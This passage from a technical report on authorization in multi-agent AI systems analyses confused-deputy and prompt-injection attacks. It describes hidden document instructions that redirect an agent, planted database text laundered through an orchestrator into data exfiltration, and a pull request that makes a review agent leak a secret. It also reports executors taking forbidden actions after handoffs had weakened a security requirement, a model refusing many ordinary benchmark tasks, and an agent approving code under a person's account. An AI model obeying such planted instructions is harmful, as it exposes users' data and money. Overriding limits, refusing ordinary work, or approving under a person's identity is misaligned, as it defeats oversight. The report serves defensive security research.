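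The paper also proves that a system can't have all three of checks that ignore lineage, programs that hold other authority alongside the requester's, and safety from confused deputies. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, since a check that ignores where a request came from can't treat two requests differently on that ground. The theorem is still useful because it identifies what a designer can give up. The paper proposes giving up checks that ignore lineage, and describes stopping programs from holding authority of their own as impractical. But a company could often keep an assistant from holding other authority by starting a separate session for each user that contains only that user's tokens. Omar's token would then be unavailable while the assistant works for Emily.

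The paper is theoretical. It assumes unforgeable evidence linking each step to the next but doesn't specify how to produce it, which is the hardest part for a language model. A signed record of which request triggered which call may be enough for a conventional program, but identifying which input prompted a language model's call is still the open problem that Siu and colleagues described.

It also acknowledges that a misled program could start a new lineage. If the assistant treats adding Emily as its own routine maintenance, the change no longer counts as part of her request, and C₀ doesn't limit it. The model covers only single chains, so it doesn't yet handle a step that combines results from several earlier steps.

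Continuity also can't prevent a harmful action that C₀ already includes. If a user authorizes an assistant only to summarize a document, a hidden instruction in the document telling it to delete files fails because deletion is outside C₀. But if C₀ is the bookkeeper's whole authority, it includes paying the stranger, so the protection depends on how narrowly someone wrote the policy for the task.

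### A valid token and a request nobody made

SC Media's *After the identity fix* describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a PDF containing hidden instructions. The agent follows them, changing a customer's email address to one the attacker controls and triggering a password reset. Every credential is valid, narrowly scoped and short-lived, and the record of who delegated what is complete, but nobody with the authority to request either action did so.

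A token that names both the user and the agent would be accurate here, because the agent made the call while working in the user's session. Neither field names the PDF's author, because OAuth records who granted authority and who used it, not whose text led to the use. Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by seven elements: the chain of principals, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope, the context and the provenance. Tokens can carry much of this information, but the standards described here have no field for provenance.

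SC Media's proposal is a signed "intent digest". When the user makes a request, the software around the model signs a record of it and the operation it requires, and this record accompanies every tool call. A tool rejects any call that doesn't match the operation. This would stop the email change, because the user asked only for a summary. It would not stop the invoice assistant from paying the stranger, because the bookkeeper did ask for payments. As with any policy for a single task, the component that translates her request into an operation must do so before it reads the inbox.

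The article also recommends that an agent draft an important change and then commit it with a separate call, which checks that the draft is recent and may require a person's approval. The recency check adds little because a misled agent can make both calls, so most of the protection comes from the person's approval. Biometric Update's article therefore recommends requiring proof of approval that the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey, and a record of exactly what the person saw.

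Software could add limited provenance to a call by listing the sources the model had read before writing it. The list would not identify which source caused the call, but the service could still apply a simple rule to it. For example, the analytics application could ask Emily for confirmation before accepting an access request from an assistant that had read an outside document.

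## Who is the principal when an agent is started by another agent or by an event?

Emily typed her own request, so a token could identify her. Many agents get their task from another program. A coordinating agent, or *orchestrator*, may split a job among *sub-agents*, or an incoming email or a scheduled time may start a run when nobody is at a keyboard. Surapani and colleagues place the parties in layers, with the person whose request or data is involved at the top, followed by the operator, the orchestrator and the sub-agents. They treat the top layer as the source of legitimate authority, so every action below it should stay within what that person delegated. But a sub-agent usually receives instructions written by the agent above it rather than the person's original request.

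### How a caller becomes a user

Developers often let a parent agent call a child agent as if it were a tool. The software puts the parent's message where a person's request would normally go, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the child as treating its parent as its user. The same agent can then work for a person or another agent without changes. Anthropic's constitution also allows a parent agent to act as a child agent's user.

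One message can combine content from several parties. When an orchestrator tells a finance agent to pay Harbour Paper $1,200 today, the name may come from the bookkeeper, the amount from a supplier's email and the date from the orchestrator's guess. The finance agent treats all three as instructions from its user.

The message is also the child's only information about the job. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models build AI agents, includes a system whose orchestrator hands coding work to a sub-agent in two free-text fields, and each call starts a new conversation. In 29 of 292 builds, with no attacker involved, the orchestrator had a detail that the sub-agent needed but didn't pass it on. In one build, it left out the name of the field that held the contract under review, so the finished program never read the contract. Among the builds for compliance review, those with such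 an omission scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the rest.

### A requirement turns into a remark

When one agent hands a task to another, the next agent may treat a limit on the task as optional even when the message still mentions it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to send a vendor summary before a deadline. Sharing the summary outside the company requires a security review, which nobody has approved. A reviewing agent notices this, but the handoff note describes the approval as a formality that can follow later. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

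The experiments reproduce this in three steps. A reviewer model with the full record identifies the obstacle, a second model call writes a handoff, and an executor that sees the handoff but not the policy chooses an action. In the main set of 1,296 runs on six model configurations, the reviewer identified the obstacle correctly every time.

| What the handoff did | Requirement lost its force | Executor chose a forbidden action |
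|---|---|---|
| Stated the obstacle in full | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Summarised, but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Fitted the obstacle into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Passed through several simulated summaries | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Sun and colleagues then replayed 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, through two executors, which chose a forbidden action 85.2 per cent of the time. This rate fell to zero when the handoffs again stated that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can resolve it, and what to do meanwhile. Telling the executor to check for visible authorization reduced the rate to 1.6 per cent, but it didn't repair the handoff, so any later agent that relied on it without the check would face the same risk.

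The tasks are synthetic, and the executor was instructed to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. A real agent might ask questions or look up the policy, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in companies. They are better evidence of the mechanism, because only the wording of the handoff changed between runs, not the permissions. If a bookkeeper says "pay only invoices with a matching order", that restriction may be lost after two summaries.

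### Three protected agents and one leak

A summary can also add a request that the user never made. CaMeL protects a single agent by keeping untrusted text away from its planner, and Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether a team of such agents is as safe as its members. Their demonstration has three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2 as both planner and reader. A database agent can query job applicants' records, a notification agent can send emails and Slack messages, and an orchestrator can call the other two.

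The user asked the orchestrator to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address. In simplified form, the orchestrator's plan was:

```
info    = database_agent("Retrieve the job applicant information")
summary = reader("Summarize the following: " + info)
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie via Slack: " + summary)
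```

The attack didn't change the database agent's plan, which was a single query. It didn't change the orchestrator's plan either, because the orchestrator's planner never received the applicants' records. But the third line joins the summary to the request, and the notification agent receives the joined text as its user's instruction. That agent's planner read the planted sentence and added a second step, which emailed the applicants' data to the outside address.

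Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. Data that one agent correctly treats as untrusted reaches another agent as a trusted instruction. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, because its plan was based only on what its user had asked, but the notification agent's "user" was a message containing an attacker's sentence.

CaMeL ran without its data policies, which might have blocked the email. But a policy that accepts any recipient the user names would probably have allowed it, because the outside address appeared to the notification agent as part of the user's request.

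### Why protecting each agent is not enough

The demonstration could have been an unlucky design, so Peters-Gill and colleagues also offer a proof. It covers systems in which the agents form a tree, so that each has one parent and the user deals only with the agent at the top. They make two assumptions about what an agent will do if someone asks:

- For every tool it has, some request makes it call that tool and return the result.
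- For any two of its tools, some request makes it call one and then call the other with an argument that depends on the first result. Child agents count as tools, and both calls may go to the same tool.

The paper claims that a system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted results, such as an inbox, lacks control-flow integrity even if each agent has it individually. Control-flow integrity means that only trusted information determines the plan. The proof concerns the agent that holds the inbox tool.

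If the agent that reads the inbox has a child, some request makes it read the inbox and then give the child an instruction that depends on what it read, so the child's plan depends on a stranger's email. If the agent has no child, it must have a parent. Some request makes the parent ask the agent to read the inbox and report back, and then call it again with an instruction that depends on the report, so the email it read reaches it again as an instruction.

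The proof shows that some request makes an attack possible, but it doesn't follow that every task is at risk. A team whose agents never pass results to each other would be safe from this attack, but agents working as a team normally do pass results. The assumptions are mild for general-purpose agents. The proof also depends on an unstated premise, that whatever a parent passes on reaches the child's planner as text. Under the remedy, that premise no longer holds.

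### Separate channels for instructions and data

Multi-CaMeL, the protocol that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, gives every call between agents two parts. The orchestrator's last line becomes:

```
notification_agent(
    message   = "Send the provided summary to Julie via Slack.",
    variables = { "summary": summary })
```

The child's planner reads only the message. It can use a variable called "summary" in its plan but never reads the contents. The interpreter ensures that the message does not depend on any tool's output and that each variable keeps its CaMeL tags.

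The first rule is enough to restore control-flow integrity. Trusted text sets each child's plan, so replacing every call to a child with that child's plan gives a single plan for the whole system. The second rule lets a data policy work across agents, since the notification agent can still tell that the summary came from the database. Untrusted text may still determine which branch of the plan runs, as when the fake cookie notice steered an agent along an approved path.

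To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo. It divides the tools in the AgentDojo benchmark among two to four specialised agents per setting and adds an orchestrator. They tested each model on 949 tasks with a planted instruction in each configuration, as well as 97 ordinary tasks.

| Model | Attacks succeeded: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
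|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Mean | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |

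Protecting each agent separately removed nearly all successful attacks. About nine of 4,745 attempts still succeeded, all of them cases of boundary laundering. The gap in the theory is therefore real, but these attacks seldom exploited it. The benchmark's attacks were not designed to keep working after being passed from one agent to another, and attacks written for that purpose might succeed more often.

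These defences reduce ordinary task completion by much more than the last step improves security. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, and by 13.4 for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for the strongest two. On MultiAgentDojo, the same two steps reduced it by about 24 and 9 points across all models, and by about 14 and 4 for the strongest two.

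Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that more capable models cope better with the constraints. This is fair as a trend, but individual models vary a good deal. On AssetOpsBench, GPT-4.1 lost another 16 points when it moved to multi-CaMeL, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gained 6. Fable 5's results on MultiAgentDojo are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because the benchmark resembles an attack. On the 45 tasks it did not refuse, it completed 91.1 per cent with no protection and 84.4 per cent under either form of CaMeL.

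GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, so on this benchmark multi-CaMeL lowered its score by 21 points without preventing any attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune. The result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and in a large public competition, attackers who adapted their text succeeded against every frontier model tested.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. In some of them, a sub-agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for a nearby machine or period, and the parent carried on with that data under the plan it had already written. A requester's limits can therefore also be lost when a sub-agent returns results to its parent.

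The guarantee covers trees of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave open how to extend it to agents that share a memory, exchange messages as equals or call each other in loops. The current interpreter also has a known weakness. It can leave a trusted tag on a value that an untrusted condition determined, and that value could end up in the message. Their general principle, that information should not become more trusted just because it has passed from one agent to another, doesn't depend on how the agents are arranged.

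### Grants that can only shrink

Multi-CaMeL controls whose words can shape a sub-agent's plan, but the notification agent keeps its email tool. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a complementary approach that limits what a sub-agent can do, whatever its plan. A monitor outside the model attaches a grant to each agent. The grant records the holder, the purpose, the labels of the data the holder may handle, the operations it may perform, the *sinks* (places the data may go), how many more times the holder may delegate, and whether someone has revoked the grant.

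In the main example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator passes the formatting to a worker. A clause hidden in the contract instructs the agent to first send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address.

| Field | Orchestrator's grant | Formatting worker's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format that summary |
| Data labels | Confidential contract | Confidential contract |
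| Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
| Sinks | Reply to the user, internal systems | Reply to the user |
| Further delegation | At least one level | Fewer levels than the orchestrator |

The monitor creates the worker's grant only if each field stays within the orchestrator's:

purpose(child) ≼ purpose(parent), labels(child) ⊆ labels(parent), operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent), sinks(child) ⊆ sinks(parent), depth(child) < depth(parent).

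Here ≼ means "the same purpose or a part of it". When the worker proposes an action, the monitor checks it against the worker's own grant. The outside address isn't among the grant's sinks, so the monitor blocks the action, and the summary still reaches the user. In the job-applicant case, a grant whose only sink was Julie's Slack account would have stopped the email even after the planted sentence had changed the plan.

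Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the monitor on five office workflows under 45 attacks. It blocked all 45, but each attack asked for something outside the grant, so they rightly describe the result as a check that the code matches its rules. Their 90 longer runs, half of them attacked, are more telling. In these runs, agents using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in nine with it. The agents completed every ordinary task with the monitor in place.

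All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the agent knew about an unpublished vulnerability and was supposed to write a review comment that outsiders could read. The comment was an allowed sink, so the model could put the secret there. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores the content and volume of what an agent sends can't prevent such leaks without also blocking harmless comments. It can't distinguish a harmless comment from one that contains the secret and has the same holder, purpose, labels and sink.

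In a separate test with scripted agents, a simple list of allowed sinks had the same leak rate as DelegateGuard. In two narrower tests of five cases each, workers tried to continue after a task was cancelled or to send the wrong data through the right tool. DelegateGuard blocked all ten actions, and the simple list allowed them all.

The protection also depends on what the original grant allows. Adding one outside address to the grant "for convenience" let 30 of the 45 attacks through. In the harder tests, the monitor relied on the worker's own labels for its data, but the design calls for the software that connects to each data source to attach the labels.

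Under a strict rule of narrowing, an agent can delegate only the permissions it holds, so the orchestrator must hold every permission that any of its sub-agents will need. This conflicts with the sensible precaution in the applicants example, where the orchestrator coordinated everything but had no database or messaging tools of its own. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes instead that the receiving agent obtain its own authority for the task and check the evidence again before acting. Under this arrangement, an agent that runs simulations can't inherit a design agent's right to change files. This limits the orchestrator's permissions, but the service that issues the authority then needs a reliable way to learn what the original person asked for.

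### What current frameworks leave to the developer

*Delegation Without Trust*, the gap analysis by Dantuluri and Sundi, examines what happens if an attacker completely controls the model's output. It considers four dangers: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions beyond its task, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority. From these it derives eight requirements, which it compares with the default settings of three agent frameworks and with MCP's July 2026 authorization rules.

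| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person at every step | No | Partly |
| Authority that narrows at every step | No | No |
| Credentials that work only for their holder | No | Partly |
| Short-lived credentials | No | Yes |
| Automatic replacement of keys | No | Partly |
| Revocation that reaches every checkpoint | No | Partly |
| A complete, tamper-evident log | No | No |
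| Decisions made outside the model | No | Partly |

Dantuluri and Sundi ran an attack only on LangGraph, using a script in place of a model. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code that executes tools, and for MCP they read the specification. Their assessment of MCP is not fully consistent, since a second table in the paper marks key replacement and revocation as absent and logging as partial. The failures they report for the three frameworks are firmer and agree with Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit, which covered LangGraph. None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system.

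They also compared nine existing standards and formats for identity and delegation, and none met all eight requirements; macaroons, for instance, are good at narrowing permissions but don't replace keys. They found no agreed way to issue, at each step, a token that grants less than the last, is tied to the receiving agent, is short-lived, and is checked outside the model.

### Cancelling a task that is already running

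Suppose the bookkeeper starts a payment run and cancels it ten minutes later. The orchestrator has already given one payment to each of six workers, and two payments have gone through. Stopping the orchestrator doesn't stop the other four workers, because each has its own instructions and perhaps its own token. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should pass on a request to stop, but a worker still waiting in a queue can't receive the message.

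DelegateGuard handles this by checking the whole chain of grants when a worker tries to act, and refusing the action if any grant in the chain is no longer active. Revoking a grant also revokes every grant made from it. A worker that wakes up after the cancellation therefore no longer has permission, even if its instructions haven't changed. In the five tests of this case, the worker tried to send data to a destination that had been legitimate until the cancellation. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker likewise rejected a token whose parent they had revoked.

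This works only if an up-to-date record of revocations is available for every check. Otherwise a cancelled worker can keep acting until its token expires. Revocation also doesn't undo the two payments already made. The software has to report them to the bookkeeper, who may otherwise assume that cancelling the run cancelled them too.

Revocation is harder when the chain of delegation extends outside the company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can cancel its own sub-agents directly. If one of them has passed part of the job to a supplier's agent, cancellation depends on the supplier honouring it. If the job went to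 an unknown agent on the internet, the company can only refuse further requests.

### Runs with nobody present

A chain of sub-agents normally has a person at the top, but it may be unclear whether an automatic run does. Shapira and colleagues describe two ways OpenClaw agents can start by themselves, a "heartbeat" at fixed intervals and scheduled jobs such as a briefing at seven every morning. Their agents seldom used either, and the scheduled jobs often failed to run, so the study provides little evidence about how unattended agents behave.

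Commercial products make such runs easy to set up. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, a new email, a changed database row or a time of day can start an agent. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the trigger sends the agent a *payload*, a message containing details of the event. The agent follows its author's instructions as well as any "instructions sent through the trigger payload". The agent's author can write the payload instructions, which default to "Use content from Body" for a changed database row.

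The body may contain text written by someone else. Suppose the company connects the invoice assistant to its inbox so that each new email starts a run. A stranger's email then starts the task and arrives in the same payload as the author's directions. This has the same structure as boundary laundering, with a trigger in place of a parent agent. Multi-CaMeL's separation would suit this case well, with the author's fixed directions in the message and the email in a variable.

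The credentials raise a separate problem. According to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, only the account of the agent's maker can authenticate a trigger, and the maker is warned before publishing that users may reach data and systems they shouldn't. An agent that runs without interruption also needs the maker's credentials for its actions. Microsoft's *copilot studio agent security* (2026) lists this use of the maker's credentials as a risk, because it can give users more privileges and defeat rules that require different people to do different jobs. The maker's permissions as an employee may also exceed what the company would have given an invoice assistant.

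That limit has begun to change. In a notice reposted by itelio, Microsoft announced a preview, starting 30 July 2026, of triggers that run with the credentials of the person using the agent. Triggers built the older way work as before.

### The sender, the operator or nobody

*AuthorityLens* (2026) uses much the same definition of a principal as Saltzer and Schroeder, and allows a principal to be a person or an agent if its contributions are individually attributable. By that standard, a stranger who emails an invoice isn't the principal of a run that pays it, because the company has granted him no right to its money. A clock that starts a run can't be its principal either. But the definition doesn't determine how much the email's content should count, and the inbox-driven assistant's freedom depends on the answer.

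| Principal of the run | Permissions the run may use | What happens to an emailed invoice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender | What the sender could do or request | The assistant acknowledges it or reports its status | It can't pay genuine invoices, and it must know who the sender is |
| The operator | What the operator has allowed for this kind of event | The assistant pays it if it matches an open order | The email can exploit anything the operator's rule leaves open |
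| Nobody | Reading only | The assistant files it for the bookkeeper | A person has to act on every invoice |

Treating the sender as the principal works well when the sender has an account. Employees are allowed to reset their own passwords, so an agent handling an employee's reset ticket can act with that employee's permissions, as Microsoft's preview appears to allow. If the ticket asks to reset a colleague's password, the service refuses. This approach fails for much of what companies want done with an incoming ticket, such as looking up internal notes or assigning an engineer, because customers aren't allowed to do those things themselves, even though they are allowed to trigger them by writing in.

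Treating the operator as the principal works for these tasks only if the operator's rule, not the ticket, determines what the agent does. Under the rule "Assign each ticket to the team for that product", the customer can only influence which team gets the ticket. A rule such as "Do what the customer asks" gives the customer the operator's authority, which makes the agent a confused deputy by design.

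A run with no principal can still be useful. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) separates permission to submit work from authority to carry it out. In the set-up it reviews for agents on customers' computers, the program that runs tasks starts in read-only mode, with an empty tool list and no permission to act, and submitting a task doesn't change that. A protected action requires current authority for that task and, where the policy requires it, a person's decision. A stranger can therefore submit many requests without causing a payment.

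If the bookkeeper sets the assistant to pay due invoices every Friday, no outsider starts the job. She is the principal, and the schedule is a standing request from her. Her permissions may have changed since she wrote it, so the software should check them each Friday and stop the job if she has left the company. The run also reads the same inbox as before, and the stranger's email is no more trustworthy because the bookkeeper scheduled the run. Where an agent can create schedules itself, the record must show whose request led to the schedule. Otherwise a job that a stranger persuaded the agent to create would look like the owner's.

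### A stranger's pull request

On a public software project, anyone can submit a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, and many projects could have an agent review each one. The record is fairly clear when a developer assigns work to GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), the changes name the agent as author and the person who assigned the work as co-author, and the agent can't approve or merge a pull request. When a stranger's pull request triggers a review, nobody has assigned the work. A maintainer switched the agent on earlier, and the stranger chose when it would run and what it would read.

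If the stranger is the principal, the agent may read the public code and post a comment, as the stranger could, but it has no access to passwords or unpublished reports. The operator may want to give it more access, because a reviewer that knows about unpublished vulnerabilities would catch more problems, but DelegateGuard kept leaking in this workflow. The pull request can contain instructions to reveal the secret, and the agent can then leak it in its public comment. Permission checks alone can't stop this, so the agent should either lack the secret or hold its comment until a person has read it. Holding the comment amounts to treating the run as having no principal, at least for publishing.

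A person's approval is then the main safeguard before the code enters the project, but an approval from a person's account may not have come from that person. *Who Approved This?* (2026) is a case study by the technical lead of a three-person engineering team at a financial start-up. One of the lead's agent sessions reviewed the engineers' pull requests and approved them through the lead's GitHub account. No agent had its own GitHub identity, so nobody could tell from the account name whether the lead or the session had given an approval. The lead had knowingly delegated those decisions, but the agent's approval would have counted as a colleague's under a rule that someone other than the author must approve each change.

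## How should an agent decide whose request it is serving?

In the capability design that Hardy proposed, a deputy never has to decide whose request it is serving, because each request arrives with its own authority. Surapani and colleagues say this design would also prevent the confused deputy problem in agents, because untrusted text couldn't make a component use authority beyond the references it holds. But none of the frameworks they reviewed follows the design all the way from the user to the tool, and they say that combining it with tasks written in ordinary language is unexplored.

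That combination is the hard part, because Hardy's customer handed over a file, while the bookkeeper gives an instruction in words. A person or model has to turn "pay this week's invoices" into references to particular suppliers, then choose among them while reading text that strangers wrote. Rajani and colleagues showed that even when a deputy holds only proper references, an outsider can still influence what it does with them. Capabilities therefore remove part of the decision and leave the rest to whoever or whatever interprets the request.

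### Five rules

Most proposals for handling the remaining part reduce to five rules. Let R(x) be the set of actions that x has a right to take.

1. **Channel.** A message has the authority of the channel that delivered it, as recorded by software, and nothing in its text can raise that authority. The nearest published version is the "source authorization" property of Siu and colleagues, which adds an exception for outside instructions that serve the user's task.
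2. **Intersection.** When an agent acts for a requester p, it may use only R(p) ∩ R(agent). If the request passed through several programs, the intersection includes them all.
3. **Drop.** When an agent reads something, it loses every right that the author lacks. If C is the agent's current set of rights and q wrote the text, the new set is C ∩ R(q).
4. **Declaration.** Each action names the principal whose authority it uses, and the service checks that principal's rights.
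5. **Ask.** If it is unclear who is behind a request, or whether they may make it, the agent stops and asks a person who can settle the matter.

The drop rule comes from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. David C quotes it in his article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, saying that when a model processes a party's information, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". Taken literally, the rule would give an agent the chief executive's rights when it reads an email from the chief executive. Using the intersection of privileges avoids this and fits David C's example, in which a model that reads email from strangers gets no privileged tools.

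The declaration rule is Hardy's "switch hats" call in general form.

### Five cases

The same five situations make it possible to compare the rules:

- **Invoice email.** The bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices, and a stranger's email gives a new account number for a regular supplier.
- **Salaries.** A colleague logs in and asks for everyone's salary. The assistant may read the HR database, but the colleague may not.
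- **Pull request.** A maintainer has set up an agent to review proposed code, and it can read unpublished vulnerability reports. A stranger's pull request tells it to quote one in its public comment.
- **Relayed approval.** The bookkeeper asked a summarising agent for a list of invoices. That agent tells the payment agent that she has approved $4,000 for Harbour Paper, a claim it picked up from an email.
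- **Disagreement.** The bookkeeper tells a shared assistant to pay Harbour Paper today. The purchasing manager, who may put payments on hold, tells it to wait because part of the delivery is missing.

The table gives the result of applying each rule alone. The results are inferred from the wording of the rules, not from experiments, and they assume that the software enforces each rule perfectly.

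| Case | Channel | Intersection | Drop | Declaration | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice email | Ignores the email's orders, but may copy its account number | Pays the stranger, because the bookkeeper may pay anyone | Blocks the theft and all genuine payments | Pays the stranger if the call names the bookkeeper | Works if the new account prompts a question |
| Salaries | No answer, because the login is genuine | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses if the call names the colleague | Works if the agent asks HR, not the colleague |
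| Pull request | Ignores the order | Keeps the agent away from the reports | Does the same, unless the agent has already read one | Refuses access if the call names the stranger | Works if a maintainer sees the comment first |
| Relayed approval | Pays if the other agent's channel counts as the user's | Refuses, because the summarising agent may not pay | Refuses if the email's origin is still on record | Refuses if the service wants proof from the bookkeeper | Works if the agent asks the bookkeeper directly |
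| Disagreement | No answer | No answer, because each may do what they ask | Can neither pay nor place a hold | No answer, but the log shows whose order the agent followed | Works if someone has the power to decide |

Asking is the only rule that gives a good result in every row, and only if the agent notices the problem and asks the right person.

### When the channel is genuine and the sender is not

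A stranger can write anything in an email but can't send it through the bookkeeper's login. Siu and colleagues illustrate why the source matters with an instruction to delete the file with ID 13. The words are the same in an attack and in an ordinary clean-up, so a filter that examines only the text must get one of them wrong.

The channel rule fails when somebody steals the account, because a thief logged in as the bookkeeper has her authority. Messaging the account is a poor way to check for theft, since the thief may be the one who replies. The agents Doug and Mira made this mistake when they tested a claim of theft by messaging the account that was supposedly stolen. Other controls have to limit the damage. The intersection rule limits the thief to the bookkeeper's own rights, and a per-task limit or a required passkey tap can restrict payments further. To pass the passkey check, the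 thief would have to steal her passkey too.

The rule also needs an accurate list of what each channel means. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes agents that companies now deploy to deal with other people, such as the voice agents in the Qwen app and Honor's YOYO, which call restaurants to make bookings. Most agent software and training assumes that the agent should help the person it is talking to, but on a call to a vendor, that person is on the other side. The paper calls this the "multi-party loyalty problem".

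Suppose the company's purchasing agent negotiates with a paper supplier by phone, and the salesperson asks for the highest price the agent may accept. If the software labels the salesperson's words as the user's, the channel rule gives the supplier a user's authority. Before the call starts, the developer has to set the label to "counterparty", which carries no power to give instructions.

Messages between agents cause a similar problem. Reid and colleagues attribute it to models implicitly trusting upstream output, since developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. A payment agent that treats its parent as its user will therefore accept the false approval. Under the channel rule, the software would treat the message as a statement from the summarising agent and require the bookkeeper's approval to arrive separately.

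### Rights a requester has and effects a requester may cause

Ordinary software has long used the intersection rule. Java and Microsoft's .NET run code from sources they trust to different degrees, and protect sensitive operations through *stack inspection*. Before deleting a file, for example, the system examines the chain of functions that are waiting for the current one to finish. *Stack Inspection* describes this chain as a compound principal, whose rights are the intersection of the rights of every function in it. If an untrusted applet calls a trusted library to delete the password file, the deletion fails because the applet is in the chain.

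The rule is too strict for a deputy that exists to do what its users can't. An employee has no right to write to the password database, but should be able to get a password reset. Rajani and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they defined freedom from confused deputy attacks. Their first definition requires one of two conditions for every protected resource:

- the adversary cannot affect what the resource finally contains;
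- the adversary could have written the same content there directly.

A compiler that charges customers by program size fails this test even when no one attacks it, because a customer who can't write to the billing file can still influence it by submitting a longer program. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer mark a section of code as *endorsed*, meaning that it deliberately acts on someone else's behalf, and they exempt that section from the definition.

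For an agent, the equivalent is a narrow tool that a named group may use even though its members lack the underlying rights. The intersection then covers what a requester may *cause*, which is the set C₀ in *Proof-of-Continuity*. Someone has to write that set down. For example, the company might let all staff ask for the average salary of any team of ten or more without giving them access to the HR records.

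Endorsing a tool carries its own risk, as this example shows. Suppose a team of ten has an average salary of $50,000, and after one person joins, the average is $51,000. Anyone who asked both times can calculate the newcomer's salary:

11 × $51,000 − 10 × $50,000 = $61,000.

A series of questions can reveal protected information even when each one is permitted. Surapani and colleagues point to the same weakness in statistical databases, where "tracker" attacks combine answers that look safe one at a time. The developer of an endorsed tool has to consider everything a series of calls could reveal, which takes more work than checking a permission.

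The intersection rule is also too strict for relayed requests. It blocks the false approval only because the summarising agent has no right to pay, and it would block a true approval for the same reason. Dantuluri and Sundi avoid this by requiring that the authority at every step trace back to a human grant. The payment agent would then look for the bookkeeper's grant and ignore how much power the messenger has. *Beyond Proof of Possession* adds a second limit. Besides its authority, each request carries a condition ρ on which kinds of program may continue it, and that condition can only become stricter:

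ρᵢ₊₁ ⇒ ρᵢ.

In principle, a condition like this could let the bookkeeper's payment request pass through several agents but allow only programs the company classes as payment agents to carry it out. The theory assumes that the system can reliably determine each program's class.

### What an agent loses by reading

The drop rule addresses a weakness of stack inspection, which ignores a function once it has finished. *Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) gives the example of a trusted program that asks a plug-in for the name of a temporary file and then deletes that file. The plug-in returns the name of the password file. Because the plug-in has left the chain before the deletion, the check finds only trusted code and allows the program to delete the password file.

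Abadi and Fournet's remedy is to keep track of all the code that has run. Each piece of code has fixed rights based on where it came from, and whenever one runs, the system reduces the current rights to those the new code also has. After the plug-in has run, no code may delete the password file unless trusted code explicitly restores the right. An agent resembles the program that called the plug-in. When it acts after reading an email, the email's influence is still in the text that the model works from.

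This rule severely limits what an agent can do, because most people have no rights in the company's systems. Suppose the invoice assistant looks up a supplier's address on a public web page. The page's author may not pay anyone from the company's account, so the assistant may not either once it has read the page. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) considers agents that operate a computer through its screen, which mixes trusted and untrusted material, and concludes that treating the whole screen as untrusted would keep the agent safe but make it useless.

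This problem arose in operating systems long before agents existed. Some use a low-water-mark policy, which lowers a program's trust level when it reads less trusted data. Stony Brook University describes the side effect as *self-revocation*, in which a program loses its rights partway through a job and fails in ways its programmers never planned for. An invoice assistant under this policy could pay three suppliers, then lose the right to pay the rest when it opens a fourth, less trusted email.

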